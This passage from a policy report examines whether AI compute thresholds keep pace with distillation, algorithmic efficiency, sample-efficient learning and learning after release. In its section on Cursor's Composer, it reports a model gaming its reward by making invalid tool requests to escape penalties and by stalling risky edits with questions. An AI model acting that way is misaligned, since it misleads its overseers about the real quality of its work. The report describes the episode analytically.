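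A uniform multiplier would also be unfair to the many developers who distil from a weak teacher, because their student models can't inherit a dangerous ability that the teacher lacks. New York's original law avoided this by covering a distilled model only if the teacher was itself a frontier model. Similarly, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted a fine-tuned model as covered in its own right if a developer had made it from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, at a cost of more than $10 million. Under these rules, someone has to establish where a model came from, which is easy when a company distils its own model but hard when it has collected answers from another company's model.

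If OpenAI or Google distils one of its own frontier models, the student model falls below the threshold, but the company remains a frontier developer with duties for its larger models. If another company trains the student on answers from a rival's model, it may have no frontier model and so no duties. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would have large developers watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and report it to the government, which would then at least know that such a student might exist.

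Distillation and algorithmic progress overlap, so multiplying their effects would count some gains twice. When this year's small model matches last year's large one, part of the improvement may come from a teacher model whose compute is not included in the comparison.

### Whether the strongest models stay above the line

Everyone can use better algorithms, including the companies with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described an access effect, in which more developers become able to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, in which those with the largest budgets use the same improvement to train a better model. New abilities, including dangerous ones, would then tend to appear first in the largest training runs, which a compute threshold can cover.

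On this view the erosion of the threshold matters less, because a regulator hears of a dangerous ability before it spreads. The warning lasts until the compute needed for that ability has fallen to the line:

warning time = h × log2(C0 / threshold)

If the first model with the ability used 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26, a government would have 27 months of warning if the compute needed halves every 8 months, or 7 months if it falls 60-fold each year. If the first model used only 2 × 10^26 operations, the warning would last a single halving time. The government could use that period to strengthen its defences, but it would still have no special oversight of later models trained below the threshold.

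There is no warning if a frontier model starts out below the line, so the details missing from McCandlish's post matter a great deal. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then have cut the compute needed to a third. On those assumptions, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, and a better model would take more. Kaplan expects that the frontier may not require such large runs. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the training compute for each of its models.

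Forecasts made in 2025 pointed to the opposite problem, a line that catches too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. If more companies do what Anthropic says it has done, both forecasts will be too high.

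Whether the line is too low or too high depends on its purpose. By 2030 a model trained with 10^26 operations will be far behind the frontier, so people who want to track the most advanced models will want to raise the line. People who want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability will want to lower it, because they will worry about the models below it. They will not mind having 200 models above the line, since all of those are likely to be at least as capable as the ones that prompted the law.

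There are proposals both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Anthropic wants the US to lower its legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

### Lowering the line

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, engage an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may keep falling and that a threshold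 based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

Sacks attacked the lower number in October, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point on 30 November, arguing that audits and reports cost companies of any size about the same, so large laboratories can afford them but smaller rivals, which often compete by offering cheaper and more specialised models, cannot.

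He has a point if we consider only compute. Clark calculates that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the June framework would exempt that start-up, since it would have neither the revenue nor the research budget to be covered. Whether his objection holds therefore depends on whether the bill kept those two conditions. If it did, the objection applies only to companies that have already become large, and it rests mostly on the word "eventually".

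In response to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its competitors, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Sacks does not mention that the revenue and spending conditions would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and falling compute requirements make such companies more likely.

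Lowering the threshold once helps only for a limited time. Moving the line from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets 27 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, or 7 months at the highest estimate. The legislature could instead write the formula into the law, so that the threshold halved automatically every 8 months. The line would then reach 10^24 in about four and a half years. A training run of that size costs around $700,000 at Clark's prices, and the law would cover universities and many harmless models. According to *The Closing Window*, if progress continues, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and if a single consumer graphics card were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

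A fixed formula would also be wrong whenever the halving time changed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators instead give models a broad set of capability tests and, when a model reaches a given level with less compute than the previous best, lower the threshold to match. The proposal is part of a plan to halt large training runs altogether, but it would work the same way in a law that only requires safety tests.

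California nearly adopted something similar. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a definition continues to cover models of the same ability as better methods reduce the compute they need, without a new statute. But it also requires developers to predict how well a model will perform before training it, and the legislature later replaced the clause with definitions based on compute and cost.

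Either approach requires knowing how much compute the most efficient models used. Those models are the most likely to fall below the line, where developers have no duty to report their compute. McCandlish volunteered some information and said that sharing it was a competitive disadvantage. A regulator that relied on such disclosures would learn about efficiency only when companies chose to accept that disadvantage.

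A threshold could instead be a fixed share of the largest training run to date, such as a tenth. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable and suit a law meant to track the frontier, but it would be bad at catching models that reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose the largest run today used 10^27 operations, putting the line at 10^26. If the largest runs grow by 4.1 times a year, the line will be at about 1.7 × 10^27 in two years. Over the same period, with a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 model will fall to about 1.25 × 10^25, more than a hundred times below the new line. A relative threshold also depends on the developer that uses the most compute, which may not have the best model. If one company spent 10^28 operations on a mediocre model, the line would rise to 10^27, and rivals that used less compute than that would be released from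 their duties, however capable their models were.

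## Systems that learn from little data

Better algorithms have so far cut the compute needed to train models, but the models still read trillions of tokens. By adulthood, a person has heard and read only roughly 200 million tokens' worth of language, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay on the website of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A machine that learned from as little data as a person does might become dangerous after a training run far too small to reach any compute threshold.

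Sample efficiency is how much a system learns per example or per unit of experience. It differs from algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained per unit of compute, which alone determines whether a model of a given ability can stay below a compute threshold. Either can improve without the other. Most language models read text in word fragments instead of single bytes, and Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* cites evidence that much of the benefit comes from shorter sequences, which let a model take in more text for the same compute. This gain is in algorithmic efficiency, not sample efficiency, because the model learns no more from each page. A developer who trains a model on the same small library hundreds of times gets more out of each page but uses more compute.

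### Trading compute for data

Researchers have begun to study using extra compute to make up for limited data, because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, repeated passes over the text helped at first, but then the models began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers countered this with much stronger weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. They also used ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reached a loss that the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match. Their more often quoted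 figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the data, trained most new copies partly to imitate the one before, and combined the copies' predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined copies were about 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline. By the rule of thumb for training compute, those passes took 6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × (9.6 × 10^10), or about 10^21 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 12.9 times as much text for one pass would take about one seventy-fourth of that.

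The compute needed to make up for limited data can fall. The same method needed about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that past a certain point, which depends on the data, more repetition is counterproductive and the compute is better used on a larger model.

Sample efficiency of this kind takes more compute, so a company that made up for a shortage of text with extra passes would be more likely to come under the law. But Kim and colleagues report two results that complicate this. In one, they continued training an existing model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent on average across three tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion. If each of the eight made two passes, they processed 64 billion tokens between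 them, so this saving in data may not have required much extra compute. In the other, they distilled an eight-model ensemble into one small model that kept 83 per cent of the benefit. If the European Commission treated the ensemble as a parent model, the compute used to train it would not count towards the small model's total.

These experiments are tiny by commercial standards. The largest data set Kim and colleagues used to test whether their gains persist had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the number used to train Llama 3 405B.

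Simulated experience is another way to learn from little data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a video game and plans its moves inside that model. After about two hours' worth of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, though it did badly on several that require long exploration. The program needs few real moves because it simulates a great many, and a law based on the number of operations would include the computation for those simulated moves. The essay also describes a method that saves both data and compute, in which a model first trains on patterns generated by simple grid programs and then learns language up to 1.6 times as fast. It predicts that such easy gains will run out, leaving mainly methods that need more compute for each real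 example.

### A human lifetime in operations

The best reason to doubt that conclusion is the brain. Suppose it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so

lifetime compute ≈ 10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The total covers everything the brain does in those years, including seeing, moving and sleeping as well as learning.

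The answer depends on the first number, the brain's operations per second, which is the least certain part of the calculation. Joe Carlsmith's method of estimating it from the mechanisms of neurons and synapses gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

| Brain's operations per second | Thirty years, in FLOP | Compared with the EU line of 10^25 | Compared with the American state line of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
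| 10^13 | About 10^22 | 1,000 times lower | 10,000 times lower |
| 10^15 | About 10^24 | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |
| 10^16 | About 10^25 | Roughly equal | 10 times lower |
| 10^17 | About 10^26 | 10 times higher | Roughly equal |

Much of the spread comes from disagreement over how much of a neuron's activity matters. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that biology is full of detail that serves no useful function. He points out that engineers need a physics model with 22 parameters to describe a transistor, although in a computer it only switches on and off.

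Another way to estimate the total is to treat the brain as a very large language model. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts a young person's experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, counting sight and sound as well as words. With one parameter per synapse and 10 to 100 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives between 9 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a brain-sized network of today's type on a child's experience would therefore take an amount of compute close to the existing thresholds. A human-level learner that needed far less would have to work differently from a scaled-up language model.

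### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. In his account, the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and the design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Different learning algorithms, such as LSTMs and transformers, have different curves relating compute to performance, so the curve for language models could not be used to predict the curve for this undiscovered algorithm.

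Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could train from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. If GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is the reference, that is 2 × 10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10^21 operations, and at $2 an hour each they would cost less than $7,000. Both totals are below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission takes as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, so the EU's lighter duties for such models might not apply either. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, and that knowing where all the large data centres were would help governments only marginally.

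His figure of 2 × 10^22 equals thirty years at about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a rate close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He doesn't defend the figure in the post but refers readers to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which argues that the brain's own computation is a good upper bound on what a machine would need. This assumes the machine's designers have found an algorithm as good as the brain's. Even if his figure were 100 times too low, the system would remain below both thresholds.

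Nobody has built such a system, as Byrnes agrees. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, he wrote that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He takes this as a sign that something important is missing. The essay instead attributes most of the difference to ordinary causes. A teenager starts driving lessons with years of experience of objects and motion, and the essay estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains.

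That explanation has trouble with people who are born deafblind, whose general intelligence does not suffer from the missing data. Nor does the brain's size account for the gap, if the usual scaling law holds:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold. Counting all of a person's sensory experience as data still leaves a gap of a hundredfold or more.

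None of this settles how much compute is needed. Byrnes says he expects a low figure mainly because of his view of what the brain computes, not because of sample efficiency. According to the essay, human-level training probably needs at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can provide, so compute governance will stay relevant. That may be right for rules about data centres. But a thousand times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 is 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's, so even the essay's minimum wouldn't bring the system under the American state laws.

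Byrnes also expects language models to remain useful tools and never become autonomous researchers. His estimate of the brain's computation doesn't depend on that forecast. But if the forecast is wrong, language models may reach the dangerous abilities first, or help find the algorithm he fears.

### Sutskever's fast learner

At least one well-funded company, Safe Superintelligence, has set out to build a system that learns from little data. It is run by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and walking, but is unlikely to explain why they learn mathematics and programming so well, since both are too recent. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning.

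In an interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever described the system he had in mind as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. Such a system might be unremarkable when its developer tested it before release, however much compute was used to train it.

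Sutskever did not claim that a system that learns from little data would need little compute. He said that neurons may compute more than people think, which would make the task harder, and that much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system. He declined to describe his method. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company had raised $3 billion and that little else was known about it. His plan is evidence that serious researchers are pursuing sample efficiency, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

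He was more definite about how much compute research needs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tested it at larger and larger scales, so a company with 50 ideas and modest compute may not be able to tell which of them is the next transformer. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

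If Patel is right, a large company is more likely than a small group to find the algorithm. This would reassure a government that watches large companies, but it wouldn't put the finished model above a compute threshold. Since failed experiments don't count toward the EU's threshold, a developer could use 10^27 FLOP on the search and 10^23 on the resulting model.

### Whether large developers would get there first

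A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a better case for the threshold, arguing that someone will have a crude version of the algorithm, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, before anyone has the complete one. A developer with a very large cluster could make up for the inefficiency with compute, and would probably also add 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data. The commenter expects such a developer to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This is the performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied to an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

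Whether the crude version would cross a compute threshold again depends on how much computation the brain does. A thousand times the middle estimate for a human lifetime is 10^27 FLOP, above every threshold now in force. With the lowest estimate, the total is 10^25 FLOP, which only just reaches the EU's threshold and is a tenth of California's.

Byrnes doubts that there would be a long crude stage. He estimates that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work, and he thinks a single training run might cover the whole distance. The commenter replies that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet still took many years of research. Go programs, too, spent years passing through the human range. This history favours the commenter's view, but it comes from methods that Byrnes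 expects the new one to replace. If the commenter is right, a threshold would probably let regulators first see the new kind of system at a large company. They would then have perhaps a year or two to write a rule for later versions that need little compute.

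## Learning that continues after release

Sutskever's "15-year-old" would acquire most of its skills after release. Current AI products already learn from use in more modest ways. Some store what they learn as text that the model rereads later, and others update the model's weights. Deployment-time learning is any lasting gain in what a system can do that comes from its use after release, and it includes both methods. Continual learning is the narrower term for learning that changes the weights, although many writers use it for both.

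### From a conversation to the weights

The most temporary form is text in the context window, which is everything a model can take into account while it answers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares a window of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book that the model can recall perfectly. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a few examples in its context window. But this gain disappears when the conversation ends, so it becomes deployment-time learning only if a person or the system itself saves it.

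The simplest way to save what a system has learned is in notes. Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations and add the summary to the start of the next one. Coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with software tools, read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Larger collections can be handled by retrieval, in which a program searches a database for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. A skill is a folder of instructions and other material, sometimes including working code, that an agent opens when a task calls for it.

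An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says that each adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters suit small changes better than large ones. Google lets customers train them for its Gemini models. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that an agent could cheaply acquire skills as removable adapters, but warns that new lessons can interfere with old ones.

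A full update changes the model's own weights. A provider can update a separate copy for one customer, or it can use lessons from all its users to update the model they share.

| Form | What changes | Who usually controls it | Can people inspect it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | The current input | The user and the company running the product | Yes | End the conversation |
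| Saved notes and memory | Text added to later conversations | The user, the provider or the model itself | Yes | Edit or delete the note |
| Retrieved documents | The database that the system searches | Whoever runs the database | Yes, but a large collection is hard to review | Remove the document |
| Reusable skills | Instructions and code that an agent can open | The user, the customer or the agent | Yes | Delete the folder |
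| Adapters | A small set of added weights | Whoever trains the adapter | Only by testing the model | Detach the adapter |
| Full update for one customer | A separate copy of the weights | The provider, using the customer's data | Only by testing the model | Restore an earlier copy |
| Updates pooled across users | The weights that everyone uses | The provider | Only by testing the model | Restore an earlier copy for everyone |

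A reviewer can read an agent's note without knowing how it will affect the agent's behavior. For example, the reviewer can see that an agent has written itself a new procedure for searching a company's network, but still has to run the agent to find out how well the procedure works. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights removes a bad lesson, but also removes the useful lessons learned since then.

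Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups whose main business depends on some form of learning from use. It predicts that memory and revised instructions will spread first, because they are cheap and easy to check and reverse. Before a business lets a deployed model change its own weights, it will want to know who can see the data, how to detect examples planted to corrupt the model, and how to restore an earlier version.

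### Why most released models have fixed weights

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. The same weights contribute to many abilities, and a training step adjusts them only to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all about tax law, the adjustments can damage what the model knew about chemistry.

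Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. The human brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and with little overlap between them, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material with the new, so they don't need to retrain a model from scratch for every update. But this takes extra computation and careful testing, which is reasonable for a new version every few months and much less so for every correction a user types.

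Besides forgetting, safety and cost are reasons to keep the weights fixed. If a model learned from every rating it received, hostile users could train it to be racist. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also warn that a model could accidentally unlearn its safety training. And serving millions of people from one shared copy is much cheaper than giving each person a different copy.

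### Writing experience into the weights

One way to get more out of each update is to improve the training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The system trains the model on that list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It tries several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that raised its score most.

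A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any further training. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 per cent. Training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7 per cent, or 47.0 per cent after two rounds of practice in writing them. Training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3 per cent. The practice helped less when the model had to learn 200 passages at once, raising the score from 41.0 to 43.8 per cent.

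SEAL's more striking result is a 72.5 per cent success rate on visual puzzles, against 20 per cent without the practice. That rate comes from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because a model of that size could solve them with the right training settings. The model solved all eight when the settings were chosen by hand.

SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though they never collapsed. The system also needs questions with known answers to judge a self-edit, and a company will rarely have those for its users' recent activity.

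Another experiment, described in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), suggests why rewriting the passage helps. A model trained on a bare statement of an invented fact learned to recite the fact much better than to use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. A system that learned only from raw logs of its conversations might therefore remember many facts that it could not apply.

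Test-time training takes a different approach and updates the weights while the model reads. In the version that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe, the model goes through a long document in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch it takes one ordinary training step, based on its errors in predicting the tokens:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

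The gradient is the direction of weight change that would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. The learning rate sets how much the weights change. The model then reads the next batch with the new weights, which contain a compressed version of what it has read so far.

The original training simulates updating the weights as the model reads, so that it produces starting weights that improve quickly with updating, even if other weights would do better without it. Only the last quarter of the model's blocks change during reading, and each of those also has a fixed layer to protect older knowledge. On a document of 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer that looks back at every earlier token, and it ran 2.7 times as fast.

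The weight updates in test-time training are temporary, since the model returns to its starting weights for the next document. A saved note, however, produces a lasting gain without changing the weights. A rule that covered only weight changes would therefore include test-time training but miss saved notes, which matter more because their gains last.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to combine quick learning with lasting memory. They observe that a transformer works at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the context, adapts to every new token but keeps nothing afterwards, while its weights never change once training ends. Their model, Hope, adds speeds in between. It contains a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights once after processing a set number of tokens. Blocks that update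 often pick up new information quickly but soon lose it. Blocks that update rarely keep knowledge for longer, so the model can partly recover what the faster ones have lost.

To test this, they gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and asked them to translate into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

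Hope is still much worse than a standard transformer at some kinds of recall. On one test of finding details in a text, it scored 41.9 against the transformer's 67.3. The largest version the team trained from scratch had only 1.3 billion parameters. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved forgetting in general, and regard it as a natural consequence of squeezing new information into a network of limited size. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that the method is not a breakthrough and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google is still working on the problem. *The sleep framework*, from Google Research, presents another way for language models to retain what they learn.

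### Products that already learn from use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models' weights from users' behaviour without any special remedy for this kind of forgetting. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, which the user can accept by pressing a key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of evidence about which suggestions people want. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Cursor releases a version, records what users accept and reject, trains on the results and releases the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The speed matters because the method needs data from the version it is updating.

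The training rewards suggestions that users accept. In a simplified example, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

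The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That makes the product better, but it is weak evidence that learning from use can give a model new abilities.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole programs. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The company then checks that the new version has not become worse on a set of tests, and releases it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, the updated model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in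 the program, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are small, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may be able to add to them.

Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

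Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users complain when the work is bad. Complaints are a good check on laziness, but they do little to prevent harm to other people, because a user who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets it has no reason to complain.

The company that trains a model while it is in use may not be the one that first trained it. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. When different companies train the same model, it is harder to apply any law that depends on the model's total training compute.

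Others have more ambitious plans. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Cursor got its results in a much easier setting than the one Sutton has in mind, because programmers give quick, clear feedback on small pieces of work.

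### Whether notes are enough

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that an AI system can do a whole job as well as a person if it has to rely on notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first one tries to play and writes down what she learned. The next reads her notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel argues that no student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line, because the experience has to accumulate in a player's brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

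The example is convincing for the saxophone, which takes trained fingers and breath, but much office work is different. An experienced lawyer who joins a new firm may need little more than the firm's style guide and each client's history, both of which fit in a file. A language model is more like that lawyer than like a beginner, because its weights already hold a wide range of skills. Its notes can also include working code, which it can run in the next session without practice.

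Several writers expect this approach to achieve a lot. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write useful memories by having them take notes at the end of a task, before anyone scores their work. It points out that developers already train for something similar, because an agent that runs out of context has to summarise its progress for the next session. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks larger systems will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning, even if they learn in a different way.

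A result from late 2026 supports them. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes an Epoch AI test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. Outside testers can't normally change a commercial model's weights, so the models presumably improved by using text they carried over between games. Patel's example of a saxophone lesson suggests that notes should be bad at passing on what is learned through practice, but they seem to have worked here, although a board game is easier to describe in words.

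Learning through text may still have limits. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that models sometimes fail on long inputs because they don't reliably use the evidence in their context. A larger context window would not fix that. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning from context probably recombines ideas a model already has, whereas changing the weights could let it form new ones. Notes also cost money in every session because the model has to process them again.

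The "overhang" in that essay's title is ability that already exists in pieces and could appear quickly once someone connects them. Today's models hold more knowledge in their weights than any person does, and they learn quickly within a conversation, but they don't store what they learn there in their weights. The essay suggests that if a method like Hope worked in a leading model, general-purpose AI might arrive sooner than people expect. This depends heavily on whether the methods work at a larger scale. The published results for Hope and its predecessor, Titans, come from models hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, and learning two languages is a much narrower task than learning from years of varied work.

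The third premise of the argument for a gap doesn't depend on Patel being right, because both notes and weight updates can make a system more capable after release. But whether he is right affects what a regulator could see. If notes are enough, the important changes will be readable but scattered across millions of users' files, and the model itself will look the same as it did at release. If systems have to learn by updating their weights, nobody will be able to read the changes, but companies will make them in training runs, and can record each run and keep a copy of every version.

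### Early release and large customers

If models learn mainly from use, a company has a reason to release its best model early. Patel gives the example of Anthropic, which used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. With continual learning, Anthropic would have lost four months of experience by waiting. A rival with a slightly worse model could release it first, learn from its own customers and overtake Anthropic. The same pressure would shorten safety testing before release.

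Cursor's figures suggest that this pressure is weak so far. A 2 or 3 per cent improvement in how often users keep an agent's edits gives a company little reason to cut its testing short. The pressure would become much stronger if models could gain new abilities through use.

A lead could also widen over time, because the best model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves it further. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Switching would become harder, because it would be like dismissing an employee who has spent months learning how the organisation works. Patel expects businesses to resist being tied to one provider. He thinks providers will respond by offering discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse.

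Large customers can also run their own version of a model more efficiently. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many people at once if they share the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time. A company with thousands of employees and agents could keep its own version of such a model busy. One person with a personal version might need more than 100 times as much computing capacity for each answer.

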